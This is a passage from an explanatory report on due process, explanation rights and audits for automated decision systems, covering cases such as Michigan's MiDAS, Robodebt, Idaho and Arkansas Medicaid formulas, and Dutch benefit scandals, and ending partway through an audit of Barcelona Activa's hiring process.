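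The Houston school district rated teachers partly by how much their students' test results improved compared with a statistical expectation, and it treated low ratings as grounds for ending contracts. A private company, SAS, calculated the ratings and kept its software and method secret. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the teachers argued that they could not tell whether their ratings were correct. The district conceded that errors in data or code could produce a wrong rating. It had also told teachers that it would not promptly correct a mistake, because recalculating one teacher's rating could change everyone else's.

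The federal court let the claim go forward because teachers could not verify their scores without access to the data and methods. It rejected the broader argument that the ratings were too inaccurate to use, since the Constitution lets governments use imprecise tools. The judge did not order SAS to disclose its trade secrets, and suggested that the proper remedy for an unlawful policy was to drop the policy rather than force disclosure. The district settled that year, before a final ruling, and agreed not to end contracts on the basis of such scores while teachers could not check them.

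The two rulings do not strictly conflict. The Wisconsin judge had other reasons for the sentence, while a Houston teacher could lose a job largely because of the score. The Houston court also decided only that the teachers' claim deserved a trial. But the Wisconsin court thought a defendant could check a score by seeing what went in and what came out, while the Houston court thought the teachers needed to be able to recalculate it. The Houston view is closer to the principle in *Goldberg* that a person must be able to show that the government's evidence is untrue, but it came from a trial court and does not bind other courts.

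### What private companies owe

The Constitution's due process clauses restrain governments, not companies. A school district that buys scores from a company still owes its teachers a fair procedure, but the Constitution doesn't require one from a private school that buys the same scores. *The Scored Society* (Citron and Pasquale, 2014) concedes that the clauses don't bind credit bureaus either, despite their power over who can rent, borrow or work.

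Congress has filled part of the gap by statute. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 requires credit bureaus to use reasonable procedures to keep their reports accurate, and lets people see their files and dispute mistakes. A company that turns someone down because of such a report must say so and name the bureau, and an employer must give the person a copy before acting on the report. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must be ready to give its specific reasons. If it used a credit score, those reasons must accurately describe the factors it scored and include every principal one.

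These laws help most when the data are wrong. Since 2003, bureaus have had to disclose credit scores and the key factors behind them, but not how much each factor counted. Citron and Pasquale observe that a borrower therefore cannot tell whether paying off a debt sixty days overdue will raise the score. Like Loomis, the borrower can challenge the record but not how the software uses it.

They propose giving federal regulators full access to scoring systems to test them for fairness and accuracy, and giving people a right to challenge scores that misjudged them. Tal Zarsky's reply, *Understanding Discrimination in the Scored Society*, lists the details, including licences for scoring systems, logs of their use, test runs on varied data, and interactive displays for the people they score. Such a display could show the borrower how paying off the debt would affect the score. It could also help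 people game a score by changing whatever counts most without becoming more likely to repay.

*Big Data and Due Process* (Crawford and Schultz, 2014) goes further, proposing that notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker apply to private predictions in general. An employer that ranked applicants by their search histories would have to tell them. The police would have to disclose that they were forecasting crime hot spots and which records they used. If a company had secrets to protect, a neutral "data arbiter" such as the Federal Trade Commission would examine the data and the algorithm on the public's behalf.

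Crawford and Schultz admit that individual hearings do not suit every harm. People can't object when software never shows them a job advertisement or a housing offer, because they don't know it existed. Crawford and Schultz suggest that public agencies oversee and audit the software in such cases. These cases are a strong reason to have audits as well as hearings, since only someone who can see many users' results can discover who was left out.

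For now, people who want to know how a private system treats them usually have to sue, and a lawsuit may not get them the evidence. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants claim that a company's screening software discriminates against them. According to Duha Ali's abstract, posted in *Ali on the Right to a Fair Algorithm* (Solum, 2026), a 2026 ruling narrowed the applicants' access to the company's bias-testing data. The company may have run the same tests an auditor would, but the people its software scored may not get to see the results.

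### The European route

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in effect since 2018, covers both governments and companies. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

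EU data protection law restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In Germany, a bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau, gave her a low score. SCHUFA would not explain in detail how it had calculated the score, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The bank couldn't explain the calculation either, because it had never seen it. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that otherwise neither company would have to answer for the result. The ruling treats a developer's score as the decision when the deployer usually follows it, even if a bank employee signs the refusal.

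In February 2025, the court ruled on a case in which a mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a woman a contract at about 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, nor would a description of every step. A suitable explanation could show how much different personal data would have changed the result, which Citron and Pasquale's borrower could not find out.

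Dun & Bradstreet had also claimed trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally ruled out access where it would endanger a trade secret. The court held that a country can't settle the matter in advance with a general rule. The company must show the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' rights in each case. This allows more scrutiny than in Wisconsin, where even the judges couldn't see the method, but doesn't go as far as the Houston court, which suggested that a government give up scores nobody can check. The person affected still depends on how well an official understands the material.

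European governments have since moved to loosen these rules. The United Kingdom, which kept the regulation after leaving the EU, passed a law in 2025 that permits most solely automated decisions as long as people can learn of them, contest them and obtain human intervention. The law keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording article 22 so that companies could rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the same decision. The right to an explanation would then matter more, because more decisions would be fully automated.

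### Can a human reviewer catch the mistakes?

Wisconsin's conditions and article 22 both rely on a person to correct the software. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people cannot perform the oversight expected of them. Green also warned that the policies do harm, because a nominal human check makes it easier to adopt a faulty system and to blame the reviewer when the system fails.

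In an experiment published in 2019, Green and Yiling Chen asked people recruited online to predict whether criminal defendants would miss court or commit a crime before trial, and showed some of them an algorithm's estimate. Even with its advice, participants predicted less accurately than the algorithm did alone. They also misjudged both the algorithm's accuracy and their own. They responded to its advice unevenly, which led them to rate Black defendants as riskier and white defendants as less risky.

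These people were not judges or caseworkers, and professionals might do better. But their difficulty casts doubt on the invented example's assumption that reviewers would catch three quarters of the mistakes. If reviewers approved nearly everything and caught only one mistake in ten, a $2 million review would save households $480,000. Green argues that agencies should have to show that a proposed form of oversight works before relying on it, and that the public should then have a say in whether to adopt the system.

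The experiment is less relevant to hearings, because its participants had to improve on a prediction using much the same information as the algorithm. At a hearing, the claimant can bring new evidence, such as a payslip or a doctor's letter. In the disability programme that Eldridge challenged, 30 to 40 percent of appeals in one year led to a new medical examination. A human check is much more useful when the affected person takes part, because a reviewer with new facts has a real chance of finding a mistake. A reviewer who just looks at the score again will probably agree with it.

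### Rights to evidence as well as explanation

To take part usefully, people need information they can use to challenge a decision. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, points out that someone who learns that their risk score was 0.73 has an explanation of sorts but can't verify the score or produce evidence against it. A challenge can also fail because there is nowhere to appeal, no standard for deciding the appeal, or no correction after the person wins.

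Stewart proposes a right of "counterfactual interrogation". The affected person, or a licensed representative where the risks are higher, could submit altered versions of the person's data to see whether the decision changes. They could do this before filing a lawsuit, and the company would not have to reveal its code.

A 2023 case shows what a black-box audit can achieve. After the tutoring company iTutorGroup rejected a woman's job application, she in effect audited its hiring process by applying again with a more recent date of birth and otherwise identical details. This time the company offered her an interview. The federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law sued, and the company settled for $365,000.

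To support the proposal, Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over automated decisions from 2012 to 2025 and classified them by how much evidence the challengers had obtained.

| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Still running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

All six claims that failed with full access were against online platforms. A US law, Section 230, shields these platforms from much liability, and evidence does not help a claimant if the law does not recognise the complaint.

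The large gap between 93 percent success with some access and 9 percent with none is weak evidence that access helps challengers win. Stewart calls the findings diagnostic rather than causal, because strong cases are more likely both to obtain evidence and to succeed. Stewart also searched partly among regulators' settlements and formal findings, most of which count as successes by definition. In borderline cases, challengers who could make a specific, testable claim about the software counted as having partial access, and those with only a general complaint counted as having none, so the table partly compares good claims with vague ones. Only 11 of the cases without access had finished, and one person did all the coding.

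The right follows from the principle in *Goldberg* that people must be able to test the evidence against them, so the argument for it does not depend on those numbers. In practice, though, claimants in fraud detection could use the test to learn which answers avoid suspicion, which may be a good reason to have a representative run it. The test also does not reveal whether a rule is lawful. The woman in Colorado might discover that leaving out the stay with her sister made her count as homeless, but she would still need to know the 90-day rule to recognise the mistake. In Houston, errors elsewhere in the district's data could also have altered a teacher's score, but she would have learned little about them by changing only her own students' results. Finding them would have required every teacher's records.

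## Would an audit have prevented the best-documented failures?

In the 2010s, officials in the United States, Australia and the Netherlands used automated systems to cut people's benefits or accuse them of fraud. Courts and inquiries later examined several of these systems in detail. Simple tests before launch would probably have exposed the errors in Michigan, Arkansas and Idaho. In Australia, officials would have learned little from such tests that their own lawyers hadn't already told them. In the Netherlands, the worst harm came from a repayment rule that the country's highest administrative court upheld for years.

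### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let software decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. An audit had helped bring this about. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), the state's Auditor General had reported that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and that it had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years. The agency then hired private companies to build the software, called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS).

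MiDAS compared the income claimants reported each week with the wages employers reported each quarter. To make the two comparable, it spread the wages evenly over the quarter. Suppose a roofer earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter and then loses the job. MiDAS would assign $500 to each of the thirteen weeks, so the roofer's truthful reports of no income in the last seven weeks would look like lies.

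The software then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire to the claimant's online account. The questionnaire did not explain the basis for the suspicion, and no human took part in the fraud decision, according to Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a summary of a federal appeal ruling. Claimants had ten days to reply, and some answers led automatically to a finding of fraud. Failing to reply did too, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), and people who no longer received benefits had little reason to check their accounts. The state could then garnish claimants' wages and intercept their tax refunds. It charged penalties of four times the sum in dispute, which Government Technology describes as the highest in the nation, and some people lost their homes.

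Appeals, lawsuits, local reporting and two state audits in 2016 exposed the fault. The first audit found that judges had upheld only 8 percent of the fraud findings that people appealed, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Under pressure from Congress and the courts, the agency then reviewed the cases nobody had appealed, and its parent body, the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, published the results.

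| How the agency had found fraud | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Together, these make about 44,000 reversals, or 70 percent of the cases. Some of these people may still have misreported their income. The US Department of Labor had disallowed averaging as proof, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) explains that the agency reversed findings based on averaging unless an employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often failed to do. Even so, the state had accused tens of thousands of people of fraud on evidence that could not support the charge.

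Findings were also unreliable when an investigator was involved. The reversal rate for these cases was lower, at 44 percent, but that is still far too high for accusations of fraud, and the difference may partly reflect which cases the software passed to staff.

A tester could have found the averaging error before launch with a single invented claimant who stopped work in the middle of a quarter. Hearings did expose the error for the few claimants who got one. Officials had plenty of warning, because they were losing nearly all appeals while the backlog of cases rose to more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17 (2016). The agency stopped automatic fraud decisions that August.

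The courts never held the agency's leaders liable. In 2019, a federal appeals court let the claimants' due process case against them continue. In 2023, a divided panel of the same court sharply criticised the system but held that the leaders should not have to face a jury (Ferguson, 2023, *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error*).

### Home-care formulas in Arkansas and Idaho

Medicaid, the American public health programme for people on low incomes, pays for carers so that disabled people can live at home. For about 17 years, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgment to decide how many hours of care each person needed, commonly up to 56 a week, according to Midpage (2017), a legal research service. In 2016 the state replaced the nurses' judgment with a formula. A nurse still visited, but only to ask 286 questions. Software then assigned each person to a level of need with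 a fixed number of hours.

The patients' lawyer writes in *Medicaid Home-Based Care* that about 4,000 of the 8,000 people in the programme faced cuts, and some lost between 20 and 50 percent of their hours. Patients went without food, lay in soiled clothing and missed treatment. When Legal Aid of Arkansas sued, it discovered that the company that set up the software had accidentally failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy. The Markup's *Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?* (2020) reports that the error cut hundreds of people's hours.

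The judges stopped the formula for a different reason. In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld an order protecting the plaintiffs from cuts, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). It found they were likely to win because the agency's public notice of its new rules had not disclosed the new method. In May 2018 the trial judge ruled against the agency on that ground and barred the formula statewide until the agency had adopted it properly. Citron had warned about this lack of public comment. Neither ruling would have stopped the agency from adopting the formula, errors included, if it had described the formula fully.

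An auditor might have caught the errors by running the formula on patients whom nurses had already assessed and checking those who lost the most hours, though this is easier to see in hindsight. The test would have worked only if the sample included enough people with cerebral palsy or diabetes and someone accepted the nurses' judgments as a fair standard. The state wanted a formula partly because it considered those judgments subjective. A hearing would have been a poor substitute for an audit. It could have corrected a wrong answer to one of the 286 questions, but a patient whose answers were all correct would still have received the standard hours for that level. Officials knew they were cutting care, but they seem to have learned of the coding errors only from the lawsuit.

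Around 2011, Idaho began using software to set a yearly budget for each adult with a developmental disability. The calculation started from a constant and added or subtracted an amount for each need. One woman started at $24,476.75, lost $3,190.68 because of her age and gained $8,881.87 because of where she lived, before further adjustments. Some people's funds fell by as much as 42 percent. When they asked how the formula worked, the state called it a trade secret. The Associated Press (2016) reported that the state later offered to show them the formula if they promised to keep it confidential, but they refused.

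In *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong*, a 2016 ruling of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, Chief Judge B. Lynn Winmill described how the state had built the tool. Staff began with 3,512 records and used 733, about a fifth. They threw out some 1,300 as plainly wrong. Many others had an identity number that matched nobody in the state's systems, or impossible figures, such as a budget of $24 million for one person. The state argued that the remaining sample was large enough to be statistically significant. Winmill replied that so many known errors were a sign of unknown ones. A large sample also doesn't help if the missing records differ from the rest, and one region was substantially underrepresented.

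The state's own staff estimated that the tool gave 10 to 15 percent of people too little, or roughly 360 to 540 of the 3,600 in the programme. The state responded that the average person spent less than their budget allowed, but this doesn't address the people whose budgets were too small. Officials used to reconsider budgets on request and raised 62 percent of those they reconsidered, but the state then abolished that step.

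Patients could still appeal, but they had little chance of success. The hearing officer had no power to change a budget. Patients had to show that they needed more money for their "health and safety", a phrase that the agency had never defined. They also could not use the scored assessment booklet at the hearing, because its publisher wanted the questions kept secret. Almost 39 percent of the people in the programme had no legal guardian to help them. Stewart lists an appeal without standards as one way for a challenge to fail, and Idaho's appeals lacked both standards and evidence. According to a lawyer for the patients, one official usually responded that it was "beyond my authority and my expertise to question the quality of this result".

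A pre-use audit would have found these problems within days, since the discarded records alone were enough to stop the launch. The agency knew it had to recalibrate the tool every year but never did, and it had never counted how many people received too little. A manager testified that the agency had always meant to test the tool, but had received legal advice to halt testing during the lawsuit that exposed the fault.

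Winmill weighed the patients' interest, the risk of error and the cost of better procedures, as *Mathews* requires, and found the appeal process inadequate. He also held that the tool was so unreliable that it deprived people of their benefits arbitrarily, which itself violated due process. He ordered the state to write a plan for improving the tool and testing it regularly. In a partial settlement, the state agreed that anyone could inspect and copy its methods for setting budgets. Regular testing and open methods together come close to a public audit, but securing them took four years of litigation and more than $400,000 in lawyers' fees.

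### Australia's Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's government claimed A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The scheme, known as Robodebt, compared the income people reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. Where it had no better evidence, it spread the annual figure evenly over the year's 26 fortnights.

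Suppose a person earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the other 13 on benefits with no income. The tax record shows A$26,000, so averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight. If benefits fall by half of any income above A$200, the false debt is:

Supposed overpayment per fortnight: (A$1,000 − A$200) ÷ 2 = A$400

Supposed debt: 13 × A$400 = A$5,200

The person reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

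Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. Someone who is on benefits all year and earns A$1,000 every second fortnight should lose A$400 in benefits in each fortnight they have earnings, an average of A$200 a fortnight. Averaged over the year, their earnings are A$500 a fortnight, which would reduce their benefits by only A$150. The method therefore works only for people with steady earnings, which many people on benefits don't have. Peter Whiteford, who analysed averaging for the official inquiry, points out in The Conversation that it is particularly unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

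A simple spreadsheet check could have found this error before launch. The method also had a legal problem. Under Australian law, benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, so an average could not establish a debt without other evidence. Government lawyers advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that the proposal would need a change in the law, but the government went ahead without one.

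A tribunal also found the fault, striking down the use of averaging in numerous individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Tribunal decisions at this level were not published. An appeal would have brought the question before a more senior tribunal and into public view, but the department did not appeal. It dropped the debt of each person who won and kept sending letters to everyone else.

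The scheme had an outside review in 2017 by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government. The Ombudsman mainly recommended clearer letters and better support, and did not settle whether averaging was lawful. The government cited the review in the scheme's defence.

The scheme ended only after a woman challenged her debt in the Federal Court, where the government conceded in November 2019 that it was unlawful. By then the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). It settled a class action in 2020 for A$1.2 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts.

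A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to summon witnesses, then examined how this had happened. It held 303 hours of hearings, collected over 958,000 documents, and heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. It concluded that averaging, as the department used it, was neither accurate nor lawful (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023). Commissioner Catherine Holmes wrote in the preface that she had expected to learn how such a "patently unreliable methodology" had become government policy, and was startled by the many other ways the scheme had failed (reproduced in Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023). The report also criticised the Ombudsman's office (barnoldlaw, *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023).

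### The Dutch risk scores and the childcare benefits scandal

The two best-known Dutch cases involved separate systems. The first, SyRI, linked records from tax, benefit and immigration agencies and from local councils to find people who might be committing fraud. It gave a person points for each warning sign, with more points for rarer ones. If the total passed a threshold, analysts checked the result and could issue a report marking that person as worth investigating. The government did not tell people that such a report existed.

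In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), The Hague District Court struck down the law behind SyRI because it violated the right to private life. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a good enough reason to link records, and did not require the government to prove beforehand that SyRI worked. It objected that outsiders could not check the system. The law did not specify which facts raised a person's risk or what kind of algorithm weighed them. The government said that an inspectorate had validated the model, but the court could not see how it had done so.

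The judges did not find that SyRI discriminated. The government had used it only in what it called problem districts, and the judges held that they could not tell whether the model was biased against poorer people or immigrants. So there is no reliable count of the people SyRI harmed. An audit before use might have found a serious fault or none. A hearing would not have helped someone who did not know about the report. Of all these cases, the ruling most clearly supports making audits public, since the government claimed to have done the checking and lost because it did not disclose the details.

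The childcare scandal did far more measurable damage. For years, the Dutch tax administration demanded that parents repay their entire childcare allowance over small mistakes, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of their own contribution. Tens of thousands of parents faced these demands, which could run to tens of thousands of euros. The administration also used a risk-scoring model to select applications for checks, and one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

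An auditor with access to the model would have seen the nationality indicator at once. Without that indicator, the model would still have sent some parents into a system where small mistakes led to financial ruin, and the people who designed that system did not think it was faulty. Hearings failed for the same reason. Parents appealed, but until October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, held that the law required full repayment.

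Officials had known about the problem since at least March 2017, when a lawyer inside the tax administration wrote that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. That August the National Ombudsman also recommended compensation. A parliamentary inquiry blamed officials, ministers, parliament and the administrative courts in its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"). The government resigned a month later.

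### Repeated errors and individual ones

Michigan's figures give a rough measure of what audits and hearings can each find. In May 2017, the agency listed its reasons for reversing 6,872 fraud findings in which staff had some part. In 72 percent, the agency had averaged a quarter's wages. In another 22.5 percent, it had lacked a fact about the claimant, which it later got by contacting the person or from documents that arrived after the decision.

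An auditor who tested the averaging rule once would have found the error behind about 4,900 of those findings. But no test of the software would have supplied the missing facts about the other claimants. Someone had to ask the claimants for those facts, and hearings are held for that purpose.

Hearings also reach few people. In Michigan, appeals resolved 4,955 fraud cases, about 7 percent of the total. If judges upheld the fraud finding in 8 percent of those cases, the rate the state auditor found for appeals generally, they overturned about 4,600. The agency's later review reversed nearly ten times as many. Fraud findings stood against people who missed the notice, did not understand it or could not take time off work until someone examined all the cases.

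Hearings can still give an early warning if somebody counts the results. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so Idaho's 62 percent does not mean that 62 percent of all its budgets were too low. In Michigan, though, this selection bias was modest. Judges rejected 92 percent of the fraud findings that people appealed, and the agency later reversed 85 percent of the fully automated findings that nobody had appealed. An official who had noticed the first hundred losses in 2014 would have had good reason to stop the software and test it.

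The Australian and Dutch cases are harder for supporters of audits. An auditor who checked only whether Robodebt's software averaged incomes correctly would have passed it, because it did. An audit would have found the fault only if it also checked the results against what people actually owed or what the law allowed. Before MiDAS, Michigan's Auditor General had likewise looked for uncollected money and found it. Auditors who are asked to measure a system against its owner's goals can easily miss the harm it does to people.

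Even the right standard would not have been enough in Australia, because lawyers and the tribunal had already identified the fault and the department carried on anyway. Another report would have helped only if it were public, or if someone outside the department had the power to act on it. The same is true of the 2017 warnings in the Netherlands. Officials in Arkansas, Idaho and the SyRI case stopped only when a court ordered them to.

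### What changed afterwards

Several of the royal commission's 57 recommendations address these failures directly. The commission wanted agencies to make their algorithms available to independent experts, and a public body to have the power to audit automated decisions. It also wanted the tribunal to publish significant rulings on social security. Departments that leave legal advice in draft would have to record why within three months of receiving it, which would make unwelcome advice harder to hide. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay Robodebt's victims a further A$475 million, and a bill on automated decisions followed in 2026.

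Michigan refunded about $21 million and in 2022 settled a class action for another $20 million. It kept using MiDAS for years, with staff making the fraud decisions, before awarding Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace it, according to Bridge Michigan.

Arkansas replaced its formula in 2019, and the lawyer who had defeated the first one said that the new assessment removed about 30 percent of previously eligible people from the programme. Returning to nurses' judgment was difficult because, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported, a federal official had told the state that nurses could not use their discretion to set hours. Three patients sued over cuts under the new system and won a federal appeal in 2022. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Three disabled Arkansans obtain historic settlement and program improvements* (2023) reports that the settlement provided $460,000 in compensation and legal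 costs, and improvements for all of the roughly 11,000 people in the programme.

In Idaho, a 2016 settlement left existing budgets in place while the state designed a new tool with help from the patients, which the judge thought might take two years. The state chose another commercial assessment, and the dispute about secrecy started again. In 2023, a judge ruled that the state must either give the assessment's manual to people who appealed, or find a different vendor (Lutz, *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit*, 2023). In September 2025, the state's Medicaid programme invited the public to online sessions about how it would select a new assessment (ACLU of Idaho, *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool*, 2025).

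## What forms can an audit take, and how much access does each need?

The access an auditor needs depends on what has gone wrong, which the auditor rarely knows at the start. An auditor could have caught Michigan's averaging error without seeing the code, but nobody could have discovered that Idaho had discarded records by testing the finished budget tool.

The word "audit" does not specify how much access the auditor gets. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* notes that a law using the word may mean a self-assessment or a rigorous review by independent experts who can see the data. The auditor may be the organisation itself, a firm it hires, a regulator or other public official, or an outsider such as a journalist or academic. Some auditors examine code, some examine data or outputs, and some examine the whole decision process, including how staff use a score.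 An audit may take place before launch, once during use, or for as long as the system runs.

### Four types of examination

Two British organisations, the Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK, in *Examining the Black Box* (2020), divided these examinations into four types.

| Type | Who usually does it | When | What they need to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias audit | Researchers, journalists | During use | Inputs and outputs |
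| Regulatory inspection | Regulators, professional auditors | During use | Potentially everything, including code, records and staff at work |
| Risk assessment | Developer or deployer | Before use | Internal plans and documents |
| Impact evaluation | Researchers, policymakers | After a period of use | Records of what happened to people |

A bias audit tests for one suspected bias. In *Gender Shades*, the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran photographs of people with a wide range of skin tones through services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that guess a person's gender. The services misclassified darker-skinned women most often. A year later, a follow-up study found that all three companies had released new versions, with error rates for darker-skinned women between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points lower. Buolamwini and Gebru needed only the access any customer had. But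 a test for one kind of bias does not measure others, and a service that works equally well for men and women may still work poorly for older people.

A regulatory inspection checks whether a system complies with the law, so the inspector needs the owner's cooperation or the power to compel it. In 2020, the UK's data protection regulator was drafting a framework for such inspections, covering security and individual rights as well as bias. Few regulators had carried one out by then. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2021) still found little agreement on what regulators should inspect on online platforms, or how.

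The risk assessment is what earlier sections called an impact assessment. Canada's government requires one for its own automated decision systems. Officials fill in an online questionnaire about the stakes, the technology and the vulnerability of the people affected, and their answers determine what further safeguards they must provide.

An impact evaluation examines what changed for people after an agency started using software. The Los Angeles inspector general could not determine this for PredPol. In 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began giving child welfare staff a risk score for each family reported to them. Stanford researchers compared cases from before and after the change and found that staff had become moderately more accurate in choosing which reports to investigate and slightly less accurate in choosing which not to investigate, with no large or consistent differences between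 racial groups. The county had also changed its policies when it introduced the software, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

### How outsiders test a system

Outsiders usually have to audit an algorithm without its owner's help. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) describes five ways to look for discrimination on internet platforms. The idea comes from housing and job studies in which researchers send out matched applications that differ only in one trait, such as the applicant's apparent race.

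The most direct method is a code audit, in which researchers read the algorithm. This requires disclosure, which American regulators once ordered for airline booking systems. American Airlines owned SABRE, a system that travel agents used to book flights on many airlines. Agents noticed that the first flight listed was often an American Airlines flight that was longer and more expensive than the alternatives. The airline's president told Congress that the company had built the system to favour its own flights. In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board required operators of booking systems to tell anyone who asked which criteria they used to rank flights and how much weight each had.

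Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure would work as well now. Modern code rarely contains a line that discriminates openly, and its effects depend on the data it runs on. The discussion site Reddit published most of its ranking code, but expert programmers still argued in public about what one part did. Publication can also help spammers, so Reddit kept secret the code that protects its voting system.

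The other four methods avoid the code:

- In a noninvasive user audit, researchers ask people what a platform showed them. People misremember, and in some surveys as many as half of the answers to sensitive questions have been wrong.
- In a scraping audit, a program sends a platform repeated requests and saves the replies. A journalist at *The Atlantic* used this method to count 76,897 film categories on Netflix.
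- In a sock puppet audit, researchers create fake accounts that differ in one respect and compare how the platform treats them. The woman who reapplied to iTutorGroup with a later date of birth ran a very small version of this test.
- In a crowdsourced audit, researchers recruit real people to run the tests. In one project, Who Targets Me, volunteers install a browser extension that records the political advertisements they see.

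Sandvig and colleagues preferred the crowdsourced audit, partly because scraping and fake accounts could violate a platform's terms of service and perhaps the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a criminal law against unauthorised access to computers. That risk later eased somewhat when a federal district court held that researchers who break a site's terms to test for discrimination do not violate the Act, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK.

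These methods suit services that anyone can use. *Platform-supported Auditing of Social Media Algorithms for Public Interest* (2023) credits outside audits with uncovering harms on social media, but warns that methods built for one platform do not generalise well. The methods work even less well on government systems. A researcher who sent a benefits agency a thousand invented claims would risk prosecution for fraud, and researchers cannot open test accounts on a sentencing tool. Outsiders then depend on records that the owner releases, that a court orders the owner to release, or that somebody leaves on an unprotected server, as happened with PredPol.

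Public officials can sometimes compel disclosure. Issues in Science and Technology's *How to Investigate an Algorithm* describes the work of ORCAA, the auditing firm of Cathy O'Neil, who co-wrote the mathematicians' letter. Companies hire the firm to examine their systems. Its auditors first ask what it would mean for the algorithm to work, and how and for whom it could fail. They then read code, run statistical tests, examine training data and interview the people involved. The firm has also helped state attorneys general, who can subpoena a company's code and data. New York City set up an expert task force to review its algorithms but did not give the task force subpoena power. According to one member, the city never explained how even its simplest systems worked.

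### How a company can audit itself

An organisation's own staff can see everything and act before anyone gets hurt. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, proposed a five-stage internal audit. They illustrated it with an imaginary consulting firm with two clients. One wants software to flag possible child abuse, and the other wants photo booths that take a picture when the customer smiles.

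In the first stage, scoping, the auditors set the standard, here the firm's own ethical principles, and consider who could be harmed, with help from outside experts and people from affected groups. In the second stage, mapping, they interview engineers, record who built each part, and list the ways the system could fail, using a method from aerospace called failure modes and effects analysis. For example, a false alarm from the child abuse tool could separate a family, and a missed case could result in a child's death.

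In the third stage, artifact collection, the auditors gather the documents that describe the training data and the model's intended uses. They learn that about 78 percent of the faces used to train the smile detector belong to people aged 45 or under. Then they test the systems by trying to make them fail. They run varied family profiles through the child abuse tool to see whether it associates race or poverty with abuse. In the last stage, reflection, they compare the results with the standard and agree on a plan. The photo booth can go ahead once engineers have retrained the smile detector on more varied faces and let customers choose whether to use it. The firm may delay or cancel the child abuse tool.

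Checking the documents in this way would have exposed Idaho's discarded records. But Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share their employer's interests, and they do not specify how large a difference between groups is acceptable. A company could also choose principles that its products already meet, and nobody outside the company would know unless it published the audit.

### An audit of a whole hiring process

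Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, matches job seekers with employers. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026), a paper from the auditing firm Eticas, examined about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. The audit began by mapping how a vacancy becomes a hire and what the agency could see of that process.

1. An employer submits a vacancy. The agency has no set procedure for spotting discriminatory requirements.
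2. The agency gives the vacancy to a single analyst. Nobody has a way to compare that analyst's decisions with a colleague's.
3. The analyst turns the employer's wishes into filters and keywords, and keeps no record of them.
4. The analyst searches TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform that allows filtering by age and sex. How it matches and ranks candidates is a trade secret.
5. TalentClue returns the matching profiles. Nobody records who was left out.
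6. The analyst draws up a shortlist, without written criteria or reasons.
7. The employer interviews candidates and decides. The agency does not systematically collect the outcomes.

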